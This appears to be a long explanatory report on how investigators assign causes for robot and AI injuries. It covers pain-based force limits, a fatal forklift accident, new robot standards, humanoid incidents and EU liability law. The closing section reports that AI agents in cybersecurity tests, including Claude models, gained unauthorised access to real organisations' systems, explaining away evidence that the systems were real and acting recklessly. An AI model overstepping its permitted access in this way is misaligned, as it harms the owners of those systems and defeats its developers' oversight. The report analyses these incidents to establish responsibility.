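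With blunt surfaces, people could take on average 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in a pinch. The researchers proposed limits for a blunt pinch of 60 newtons at the temple, roughly the weight of six kilograms, and 150 newtons on the back of the hand. For blows, they proposed 90 newtons at the temple and 250 newtons on the back of the hand.

These limits are at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as are the specification's pressure limits for clamping. At that level, three quarters of people would already feel slight pain, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain.

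The proposed limits also depend on the mix of men and women in the workforce. They assume that 70 per cent are men, who had higher pain thresholds than women at many points on the body. For a blunt pinch at the breastbone, the proposed limit is 80 newtons. The researchers' statistical model gives a limit of about 51 newtons for an all-female workforce and 97 for an all-male one. It predicts that about nine in ten women and six in ten men would feel pain at 80 newtons.

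The older pressure data may have a more serious problem. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the clamping test with a control group of 11 people, the earlier 90th percentiles were on average 2.8 times as high as the new ones. Melia and colleagues had reported 335 newtons per square centimetre for the abdomen, compared with 49 in the control group. They had also reported that abdominal pain began at a force of only 36 newtons, which does not fit such a high pressure on a contact piece of about two square centimetres.

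Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but other results support the same conclusion. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 points. Behrens and colleagues calculated that these men's pain thresholds were on average only about 20 per cent above those of the men in the control group. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) found that participants began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Even at that level, only very few participants had minor bruises. The limits may therefore be low enough to prevent most injuries but too high to prevent pain.

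Behrens and colleagues also raised the opposite criticism, that pain is too strict a standard. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. The difference affects productivity because, in a simple model of a collision, the peak force is

$$F \approx v\sqrt{mc}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the impact, $m$ the moving mass and $c$ the stiffness of the body tissue. With the same arm, a limit three times as high would allow three times the speed. Employers would gain output, and workers would bear the extra pain.

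All of these studies tested only a few small spots on the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) points out that the 29 points cover only small parts of the body and that most experiments tested only clamping. A force below the limit therefore does not prove that the contact was harmless, though an investigator can still use the limits to judge whether the designers followed accepted practice.

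Behrens and colleagues also used contact pieces that were blunt or had rounded edges, but a robot's gripper may hold something sharp. OSHA warns that even robots that look harmless and lift as little as three kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. The 2025 edition of the standard gives the example of a small hot bolt, which may be more dangerous than a large box of paper tissues.

### The forklift that restarted itself

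The best-documented death involving a robot that shared its workspace with people happened in a warehouse in Washington State. The robot was a driverless forklift rather than an arm, but it also relied on sensors to stop before it hurt anyone. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a narrative by the state's FACE investigators, describes the death.

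A water bottling company used the forklifts to move pallets. The forklifts navigated with lasers and reflectors, and each had sensors to detect people or objects in its path. When a sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and employees said these strips frequently set off the alarms.

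On 9 December 2015, an alarm sounded while a 45-year-old dock coordinator was working in the warehouse. He had been at the plant for about a year. Nobody saw the accident, but the investigators believe he bent or knelt under a forklift's raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic. He was probably outside the area the sensors covered. Once he had removed the plastic, the forklift detected no obstacle and resumed its task, lowering the forks and crushing him against a wheel cover. Another worker heard noises over the radio, saw him slumped over the forklift and ran to press the emergency stop when it began to move again. The man died in hospital.

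The manufacturer instructed workers in its manual to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Pressing it would have kept the forklift still until somebody reset it by hand. Signs on the vehicle also warned people not to stand under the raised forks, and state rules required the employer to keep people out of that area.

The investigators recommended that employers include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their written procedures. They also recommended that employers train workers in the specific hazards, stress that they must follow the procedures every time, and reinforce this with refresher courses and spot checks. The second recommendation works only if workers remember to use the emergency stop at every alarm. According to Claims Journal, the plant later bought long-handled cutting tools, which let workers remove the plastic without reaching under the forks.

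Neither recommendation concerns the vehicle's design, although the accident raises at least two questions about it. Clearing the obstacle was enough to restart the forklift, and the forks could come down on a person the sensors did not cover. The manual's instruction suggests that the manufacturer knew about the restart danger. By the usual ranking of safety measures, the manufacturer should have looked for a design solution before relying on an instruction and a sign.

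The manufacturer could reasonably have defended automatic restarting in general, because a forklift that needed a manual reset whenever somebody walked past would be of little use in a busy warehouse. But a strip of plastic, unlike a pedestrian, stays in place until someone removes it. The designers could have required a reset after any stop long enough for a worker to come to the vehicle. The narrative does not show whether they considered this, or whether the company had tried to keep the plastic from tearing. Its data are labelled preliminary and it is not presented as a finding of cause, so the absence of comment on the design does not mean that the investigators found it adequate.

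After two accidents with remote-controlled demolition machines, the same investigators did advise employers to consider a technical measure, a warning system that detects when a worker is too close, along with training and risk assessment. Schoonover and colleagues describe both accidents. In one, the operator was moving a power cable when the remote control on his waist bumped against the machine, which then moved and pinned him against a wall. In the other, part of a machine came down on a worker's foot.

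### Safe, rare or uncounted

There is little published evidence on injuries from collaborative robots. Schoonover and colleagues wrote in 2019 that neither the number nor the details of injuries from newer kinds of robots were well documented. The Ohio claims are not good evidence on these injuries either, because Suresh and colleagues defined "collaborative" too broadly. None of the national records described earlier gives a reliable figure for people hurt by robot arms designed to share their space.

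One possible reason is that these robots are safe. Behrens and colleagues caused no injuries in thousands of tests at the onset of pain, so an arm that keeps within similar limits should rarely do serious harm. But this applies only to the kinds of contact they tested, not to an arm with a sharp tool or one whose owner has raised the speed.

Another possibility is that such injuries are rare because few people have been exposed to the hazard. Collaborative arms were new for much of the period that Layne studied, and some may work behind fences or when nobody is near. As with fenced robots, the records lack a measure of exposure, here the hours people spend within reach of a moving arm. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a system that tracks where people stand in a cell and adds up their positions over time. It is meant to improve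 the safety zones, but similar records from many factories could supply the missing exposure figures.

Injuries may also occur without appearing in the statistics. A robot that works within its force limits should cause a bruise at worst. Employers do not have to report a bruise to OSHA as a severe injury, and it would rarely keep anyone off work long enough to enter the German figures. Even a more serious injury could be counted with other machine accidents for lack of a robot code. We would therefore expect a lack of reports whether these robots cause no injuries or many small ones.

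All three explanations may be partly true, but the available data cannot show how much each contributes. The 23 mobile robot accidents that Sanders and colleagues found are clear evidence of harmful contact, but they do not show how often it happens.

### From collaborative robot to collaborative application

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. The second part, whose British edition is BSI's identical *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), does not use the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be "developed, verified, and validated" as collaborative. An application includes the robot, its gripper, its program, the parts it handles and the surrounding machines. The American standard, R15.06-2025, made the same change, and according to Rocking Robots it discourages the popular word "cobot".

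The change removes the common misunderstanding that an arm sold as a collaborative robot needs no fence. Such an arm might stop when it detects a collision, but the danger also depends on whether the integrator has it hold a sponge or a blade, and whether a worker's hand could get caught between the gripper and a table.

Hartmann and colleagues list what the second part now requires of integrators. These are the changes that matter most after an accident:

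| Subject | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks to consider in the risk assessment | 10 | 22, from commissioning to disposal |
| Contact between robot and person | No method for assessing it | Integrator assesses the force, the pressure and the type of contact |
| Checking the finished application | No measurement of contact | Integrator measures forces and pressures where contact is possible |
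| Information for the employer | A statement that the robot is suitable for collaboration | Limits, contact areas and moving masses, or stopping distances and the number of people allowed for |
| Restarting | No explicit definition of a restart interlock | Specific requirements for restart interlocks and resets |

The integrator can no longer rely on the manufacturer's label. If a gripper crushes a finger, an investigator can ask for the contact assessment and the measurements, then compare them with what happened in the accident. A missing measurement would count against the integrator. If the records are complete but describe a different gripper, the investigator would ask who changed it.

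That may well have been the employer, since collaborative arms are easy to move and refit. An employer that replaces a soft gripper with a hard one has changed the application, even if the arm and its settings stay the same. Somebody then has to assess and measure the contact again. A small company that set up the arm without outside help may not realise that it is responsible for doing this.

Manufacturers also have more to do. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article from a robot maker in *Machine Design*, reports that the first part now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in 2011. The first part also divides robots into two classes and specifies a maximum-force test for Class I, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. If an arm exceeds its force limit because one of its safety functions failed, the manufacturer is still the obvious party to question.

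The second part of the new standard excludes forklift trucks, so it would not have applied to the vehicle in the Washington warehouse. In Europe, national standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards, so old and new standards will overlap for a time. An investigator will need to know which edition the integrator was working to.

The standard's annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply it, but the annex with the force and pressure limits is only informative. Integrators must measure how hard the robot can press on a person, but the figures they compare the result with are guidance. Treating these figures as guidance is sensible while researchers disagree about pain thresholds by a factor of almost three. It also means that after an injury, the integrator and the injured worker could each find a published experiment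 to support the limit they prefer.

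## Robots run by learned software and the new rules on responsibility, 2023 to 2026

When a conventional robot hits someone, an investigator can read its program and find the instruction that moved the arm. Engineers wrote such instructions for the line that killed Wanda Holbrook, and rewrote them within hours. Some newer robots are controlled by a neural network, a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on examples. The network turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands many times a second. Engineers choose the examples and the training method but do not write instructions for each movement, so an investigator has no such instruction to find.

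### Reconstructing one movement

In February 2025 the American company Figure AI announced Helix, a system of two such networks for its humanoid robots. The larger one processes camera images and a verbal instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses them into a list of numbers. The smaller one combines that list with newer images and the robot's joint positions, and sends commands to the upper body, including the fingers, 200 times a second. Figure trained the system on about 500 hours of movements by robots that people steered remotely.

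Suppose that a robot with this kind of controller is putting a box on a shelf and swings its arm into a colleague. An investigator would want these records:

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Version and checksum of both networks and of the motor software | Whether the employer had approved this software |
| Instruction, images and joint positions, with exact times | What information reached the networks |
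| Output of the larger network | Whether the trouble began before the smaller network produced the movement |
| Commands to the joints, and the positions they reached | Whether the arm obeyed its commands or a part failed |
| State of the emergency stop, speed limits and person detection | Whether a separate safeguard should have stopped the arm |
| Any remote control by a person | Whether somebody was steering |

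The commands take up so little space that storage is not a good reason for failing to keep them. Helix controls 35 separate movements and updates each one 200 times a second. That produces 7,000 numbers a second, or about 100 megabytes an hour at four bytes each. Video takes far more space, and it also records everyone who works near the robot.

With the images and the exact version of the software, the investigator could rerun the moment on a computer, then remove the colleague from the images and compare the commands. If the commands barely changed, the networks were probably not responding to the colleague. That would be a contributing factor, and the investigator could look for its cause in the training examples, which may have included few people standing close by. The company that trained the networks would then have to explain its choices, even if it had not built the arm.

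Watching a robot repeat its task tells investigators less when the robot runs on learned software. NIOSH's team filmed the die-casting robot a month after the death in 1984 and could assume that the robot was repeating the same 27 steps. A learned controller may respond differently to a shadow or a slightly turned box, and some controllers also use random numbers. If a dangerous swing happens once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't appear in a thousand test runs. An investigator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

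Software updates can also make an accident harder to investigate. A checksum of the safety settings can show that the speed limit is unchanged even when the network that moves the arm has changed completely since the integrator tested the cell. An update after the accident could erase the version that caused it, unless someone has kept a copy.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm is usually safe because brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its controller keeps correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts its power can make it fall on someone nearby.

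A rough calculation shows the size of the danger. If a robot of height $h$ topples like a stiff, uniform rod, its head reaches the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gh}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres per second, 28 times the usual speed limit in teach mode. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and hips, which would change both figures, but anyone standing closer than the robot's own height would still be at risk.

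Designers can make the robot crouch or sit before its power goes off, but this requires a working controller, and a controller fault may be the reason for the stop. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a humanoid robot by the Chinese maker Unitree that moved violently during a test. The entry attributes this to the robot's balance-correction software. The testers regained control only by shutting off all power.

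Leaving the power on can also be dangerous. Landymore, a journalist at Futurism, describes footage of a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, that lost its balance in front of a crowd and thrashed its limbs on the ground. It bloodied the nose of a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. After an accident like this, investigators need to know how the robot was meant to stop and whether anybody had kept people out of the area where it could fall.

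Standards for ordinary robots offer little help with robots that balance themselves. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from the standards organisation ASTM, that they were written for static, isolated machines and overlooked balance. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new international standard, stated that ISO had neither published nor begun a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots. Novanta, a components supplier that belongs to the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work on one started in July 2025. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

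In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft open for comment. A wider enquiry normally follows before publication. The draft covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control. ISO plans to cover integration in a second part, so companies that install humanoids do not yet have an equivalent of the rules for integrators in ISO 10218:2025. According to an industry article, *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, the users of humanoids bear the risk of injuries from falls in the meantime.

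### Injuries at humanoid shows

The best-documented injury from a humanoid robot happened on 12 November 2025, when a kindergarten group visited the science museum in Xiangyang, in the Chinese province of Hubei. A Unitree robot was performing martial-arts movements there. The mother of a five-year-old girl described the museum's video to Ziniu News, which reported the case in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). In her account, the robot walked two steps towards the children, lifted a leg and spun round, and its foot hit the girl, who was standing still, in the mouth. The girl needed stitches and lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment.

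The museum blamed the operator, who it said had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It added that the robot was still in a rehearsal phase, and that the museum's contract made Anda Chuangzhan, which ran the museum and employed the operator, primarily responsible for safety. The mother pointed out that there had been no barrier, warning line or attendant between the children and a robot doing spinning kicks. The family wanted 150,000 yuan, but Anda Chuangzhan offered 20,000 beyond the medical costs, as "humanitarian" help rather than compensation it owed.

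The family also asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating logs and the investigation report. According to Ziniu News, nobody had produced any of them nine months later. The logs might have shown whether the operator chose the kick, pressed the wrong control, or chose a smaller movement that the robot carried out badly. The two sides settled within days of the Ziniu News report. The *Yangcheng Evening News* wrote that the terms were confidential, that local authorities had accepted the explanation of a misjudged distance, and that the museum's robot shows were continuing.

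A museum that lets small children gather around a kicking robot can foresee that an operator may misjudge a distance, and a barrier would have prevented the injury whether the operator or the software was at fault. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) cites the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which is hard to reconcile with the museum's account of a person at the controls. Anyone using such entries as evidence about learned software should check them first.

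Reports of other cases also leave the cause unexplained. China Newsweek, in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), reports that a humanoid in a Chengdu shopping centre left its planned path in February 2026 and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a malfunction without identifying the fault. In June, a humanoid in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen during another martial-arts show. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* notes that nobody had established the exact cause. China Newsweek found that neither venue had a physical barrier.

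The word "malfunction" can mislead. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) uses it for a robot that was copying a person's movements. If that person kicked, the robot may have worked as designed, and the main mistake was standing within range of its leg.

None of these cases is known to have led to a published technical investigation like those of the FACE programme. An amusement-park manager told China Newsweek that anyone who could afford a robot could put on shows, and that operators did not know how to comply because the industry had no common standard. The manager's park clears the area before a robot makes any large movement and posts a safety attendant beside the operator. Experts quoted in the article wanted accident reporting, operator training and liability rules for robots in public places.

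### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit in California may reveal more about how Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its products. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Gruendel says he told executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). His lawyers say the company fired him in September, days after his most thoroughly documented complaints (OODA Loop, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*).

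A Figure spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that the allegations were false and that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to KMJournal. Gruendel has asked for damages and a jury trial. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations by December 2026.

The suit does not concern an injured person, and a jury could decide it without deciding whether the robots are dangerous. A company can be wrong to fire an employee over a reasonable safety warning even if the warning later proves mistaken. The evidence in the case is more likely than the verdict to help future investigators. Test results and internal messages from before any accident would show what the company knew, and foreseeability often depends on that.

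### European duties for machines that learn

European lawmakers have tried to make some of this evidence available without waiting for a lawsuit. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 as Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. These provisions matter most for learned control:

- **Article 3** allows a safety component to consist only of software. It also defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also call for new guards or protective devices that require altering the safety controls, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.
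- **Article 18** gives the manufacturer's duties to whoever makes such a modification in the course of business.
- **Article 25 and Annex I** require an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
- **Annex III** lists the safety requirements. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years.

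The recording duty applies only to software that protects people, such as a camera system that stops the robot when somebody approaches. The network that moves the arm may have no safety function, in which case the duty would not cover the commands that caused an injury. The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that a network which stopped learning before delivery is not self-evolving, even if the company replaces it with a newly trained one every month.

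The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Article 4 counts software as a product, which was disputed in the Holbrook case. Under Article 7, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under Article 8, liability falls on the manufacturer of the whole product, the manufacturer of a defective component, and anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control.

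Article 9 is meant for claimants who lack technical evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must make certain presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. They must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

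Under Article 11, manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

### Reports that robot makers do not yet owe

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, separately requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report a death or serious injury to the authorities. The provider must report once it has established a link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later assessment of the causes,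 which would bar it from overwriting a neural network while looking for the fault.

In July 2026, before this duty applied to robots, the EU amended the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act where most rules for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a robot maker has no duty under Article 73 to report an injury caused by the AI in its machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French body concerned with occupational risks, stresses that the essential safety requirements still apply in full, although no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet.

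The amendments also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves only automation, performance or convenience does not qualify. A camera system that detects people would clearly qualify, but a network that only moves the arm probably would not. That network may therefore stay outside the reporting rules even after 2028, although its failure could injure someone just as badly. Whether it does will depend largely on how the Commission words the new requirements.

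### A broken forearm in a warehouse

In a hypothetical accident in Germany in October 2027, a warehouse robot swings one of its two arms towards the aisle and breaks a worker's forearm. The warehouse bought the wheeled robot, which went on the market that February. An integrator installed it and added cameras with learned software that slow the robot when someone comes near. Two nights before the accident, the manufacturer updated the neural network that controls the arms.

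The employer must report the accident to its statutory accident insurer and show the safety authorities that it had assessed the risks of the job. German law largely protects the employer from a lawsuit by the worker, much as the exclusive remedy rule would in the United States. The insurer pays for her treatment and can recover its costs from a manufacturer that is liable. She can sue the manufacturer herself for pain and suffering.

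To obtain the records, she has to show that her claim is plausible. Medical notes, a colleague's statement and the date of the update might be enough. Manufacturers keep the logs required by the Machinery Regulation so that they can demonstrate compliance to authorities that ask for them. To get these logs herself, she would need a court order under the law that implements Article 9. If the manufacturer then withheld the records, the court would presume that the robot was defective.

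Her easiest argument is that the arm left the robot's permitted space. If the joint positions show that it did, and the rule on self-evolving systems applies, the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement. She would not have to explain what happened inside the network. The manufacturer could still try to show that something else caused the swing, such as a forklift pushing the robot out of position.

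The case would be harder if the arm had stayed within its permitted space. She would have to persuade the court that the update probably made the robot unsafe, perhaps with records of similar swings at other warehouses. The manufacturer would need its test results from before the update. It could not defend itself by pointing out that the version it sold in February was safe.

The integrator would have to show how it assessed the complete installation and why it thought slowing the arm was enough. If the cameras failed to detect the worker, it would also have to produce the records of that safety function and, if the cameras counted as self-evolving, the outside body's assessment. A court could hold each company liable for all of her damages and leave them to divide the cost under national law. The employer's failure to mark a walkway would not reduce what the companies owed her, though her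 own carelessness could.

The employer might have taken over the manufacturer's duties if it had retrained the network on its own videos, but only if the change met every part of the definition of a substantial modification. Retraining that made the arm faster but did not require new guards or other protective measures might not meet that definition. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the employer's version caused the swing, and would need a copy of that version to do so.

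### The American comparison and the objections

An American worker with the same injury would get less help from the law before suing and perhaps more afterwards. The employer must report the injury to OSHA within 24 hours if the worker is hospitalized, but the manufacturer has no comparable general duty to report industrial robot accidents. Whether software is a product depends on state law, and the Holbrook ruling is only one federal court's reading of a Michigan statute. After a suit is filed, however, each side can demand documents and question the other's engineers under oath, as lawyers did in the Holbrook case. Many European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to the other side's evidence, so Article 9 changes more in Europe than it would in the United States.

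American courts may also infer a defect from an obvious malfunction, but they have no general rule that eases the claimant's burden of proving a defect when the case is technically complex. A worker suing over a learned controller may therefore need an expert to test the network, and few injured workers can afford one unless a lawyer advances the cost.

Manufacturers object that the European presumptions come close to making them prove their innocence, particularly when a judge finds a neural network hard to understand. This objection is strongest when a customer has retrained the network and kept no records. But a manufacturer that trained the network, sent out the update and holds the logs is much better placed than the injured person to explain the robot's movement. Manufacturers also fear that disclosure will expose trade secrets, which the Directive partly addresses by letting courts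 keep disclosed secrets confidential. They have also complained that machinery rules and AI rules overlap, and European lawmakers accepted this point when they changed the AI Act.

Advocates for injured people want the rules to go further. The European consumer organisation BEUC had asked that claimants not have to prove the defect, but the Directive still requires them to start with a plausible claim and often to show that a defect is likely. The delay in incident reporting also hurts workers, because reports from other sites might be the only sign that an accident was part of a pattern.

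The data needed to prove a claim may also be deleted before the claim is made. An injured person generally has three years to claim under the Directive, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to remain available for only one year. A worker who spends the first year in treatment could claim on time and find that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the record of what its safety system detected. The Directive presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", and courts will have to decide whether that presumption applies when the evidence no longer exists.

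## Assigning causes when an AI agent does harm, 2019 to 2026

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own steps. Most agents run on a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The model reads the result of each step and produces the next command, sometimes for hours, and nobody writes those commands in advance. A learned robot controller works in a similar way, but it can affect only what the robot's arm can reach, while an agent can affect any computer it can access through its connections and passwords, including computers that belong to strangers.

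Much of what investigators learned from robot injuries also applies to AI agents that have no physical body. Investigators can still look for contributing factors, ask which shortcuts were foreseeable and prefer a guard to a warning. It is harder to decide which party each finding concerns.

### The parties around an agent

Suppose an AI agent is removing duplicate entries from a wholesaler's database and deletes 3,000 customer records that aren't duplicates. A developer trained the language model, and a software company built a record-keeping product around it. The wholesaler bought the product and chose the task, and a clerk approved each batch of changes.

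| Robot cell | AI agent | What this party controls | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Model developer | Training of the model | Training shapes what the agent does as well as what it can do |
| Integrator | Software company | Tools, permissions and approval screens | The developer may replace the model after delivery |
| Employer | Wholesaler | Task, data and backups | The wholesaler usually can't inspect the model |
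| Operator | Clerk | Approval of each batch | The clerk does not choose the steps and is not the one harmed |

The comparison fails most seriously for the developer. The manufacturer of a conventional robot supplies an arm with a certain strength and speed, and the integrator programs its movements. A model developer supplies much of the agent's conduct, including whether it gives up when a task turns out to be impossible. In 1984 NIOSH named the behaviour of the man who died as the major factor, which drew attention away from the companies. An agent's behaviour is a characteristic of a product, so if an investigator finds that the agent behaved badly, the next question is how somebody trained and instructed it.

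The victims also differ. Most people killed by robots were workers, and the exclusive remedy rule shielded their employers from lawsuits. The wholesaler's customers have no compensation fund to claim from, but no such rule stops them from suing the wholesaler.

One company may fill several roles, as the Michigan die-casting company did when it designed its own robot cell. AI developers often do this because they also use the agents they build.

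The ranking of safety measures also applies well to AI agents. An instruction not to delete anything is like a warning sign, since the agent may not follow it. Removing the agent's permission to delete is closer to a fence. An investigator of the wholesaler's loss would ask the software company why an agent that only had to mark duplicates could delete them, and would ask the wholesaler why it had no backup.

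### The nearest human

The clerk is in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. The operator, who is nearest to the event, is blamed even if they had little control over what the system did.

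Elish drew the argument from well-known accidents and their press coverage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator in the control room made it appear closed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over. Public explanations of both accidents focused on the errors of the people at the controls.

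A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. The term also implies that the person had little control, which an investigator has to establish separately in each case. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's independent accident investigator, found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

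Elish's argument is a reason to look at the job Uber gave this driver, which was to sit for hours watching a car that rarely required her to intervene. But she had agreed to watch it, and she could have braked, so her case only partly fits the crumple zone. The same is true of the die-casting operator, who could have stayed outside the rails.

The clerk's control is easier to measure. An investigator could find out how many batches the clerk had to approve an hour, whether the screen showed the names or only a total, and what happened to clerks who refused. If the clerk had four seconds per batch and saw only a total, the approval contributed very little.

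### When people blame the machine

People may blame a machine itself when it works alone, because no human is nearby to serve as a crumple zone. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, psychologists at North Carolina State University, tested this in *Attributing Blame to Robots*. They had 164 people read about tasks that a human and a robot had failed to complete together. Inverse reports that there were 18 scenarios. Each emphasised the role of the worker, the robot or the surroundings, and participants divided the blame among those three, according to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*.

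Overall, participants blamed the human most and the surroundings least. They gave the robot almost as little blame as the surroundings when the scenario described it as lacking autonomy, but almost as much as the human when it was described as autonomous. NC State's announcement made a stronger claim, that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. That may be true of those scenarios, but the paper's overall result is that the human and the autonomous robot received nearly equal blame.

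Participants in the experiment could not blame a manufacturer, an integrator or an employer, the parties that matter most in a lawsuit. Someone who thought a company had designed the robot badly had to blame the robot or keep quiet. The result therefore shows how people divide blame between a worker and a machine, but not whether they would have preferred to blame a company.

Other experiments differ on whether people blame humans less when they blame a machine more. In one set, participants blamed a machine more when the description called it an "autonomous robot", but they blamed the humans responsible for its safety about as much as before. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) found signs that blame moves from the human user to the system as the system becomes more advanced. Its 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser.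 They blamed the system if they thought it had knowingly taken the risk, and they were more willing to think so when the description gave it more advanced abilities.

The two results may differ because the humans had different jobs. Someone whose duty is to keep a robot safe is an obvious person to blame when it hurts somebody, while the user of a clever program can more easily seem to have been let down by it. Neither experiment measured what courts or inspectors do, but both suggest that an investigator's wording can affect who gets blamed.

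That concern arose in 2026 over agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described groups of these agents as "civilizations". Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected to the human comparison because it drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility.

### Sorting the Claude findings by party

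Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, tests how well each model can attack computers by having it find hidden data on an invented company's network. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this more to how the tests were set up and run than to the models' conduct.

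In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its diagnosis. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it still called a configuration error the proximate cause, but it also faulted the models for "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness", a readiness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

A robot investigator could sort the two accounts like this:

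| Party | Comparable role | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, the outside company that built the tests | Integrator | Its test environments had an open internet connection that nobody intended; it did not detect this |
| Anthropic, as the company running the tests | Employer | Its prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search; it did not check the connection or monitor the runs live |
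| Anthropic, as the company that trained the models | Manufacturer | It left out training that would probably have helped; its checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was |
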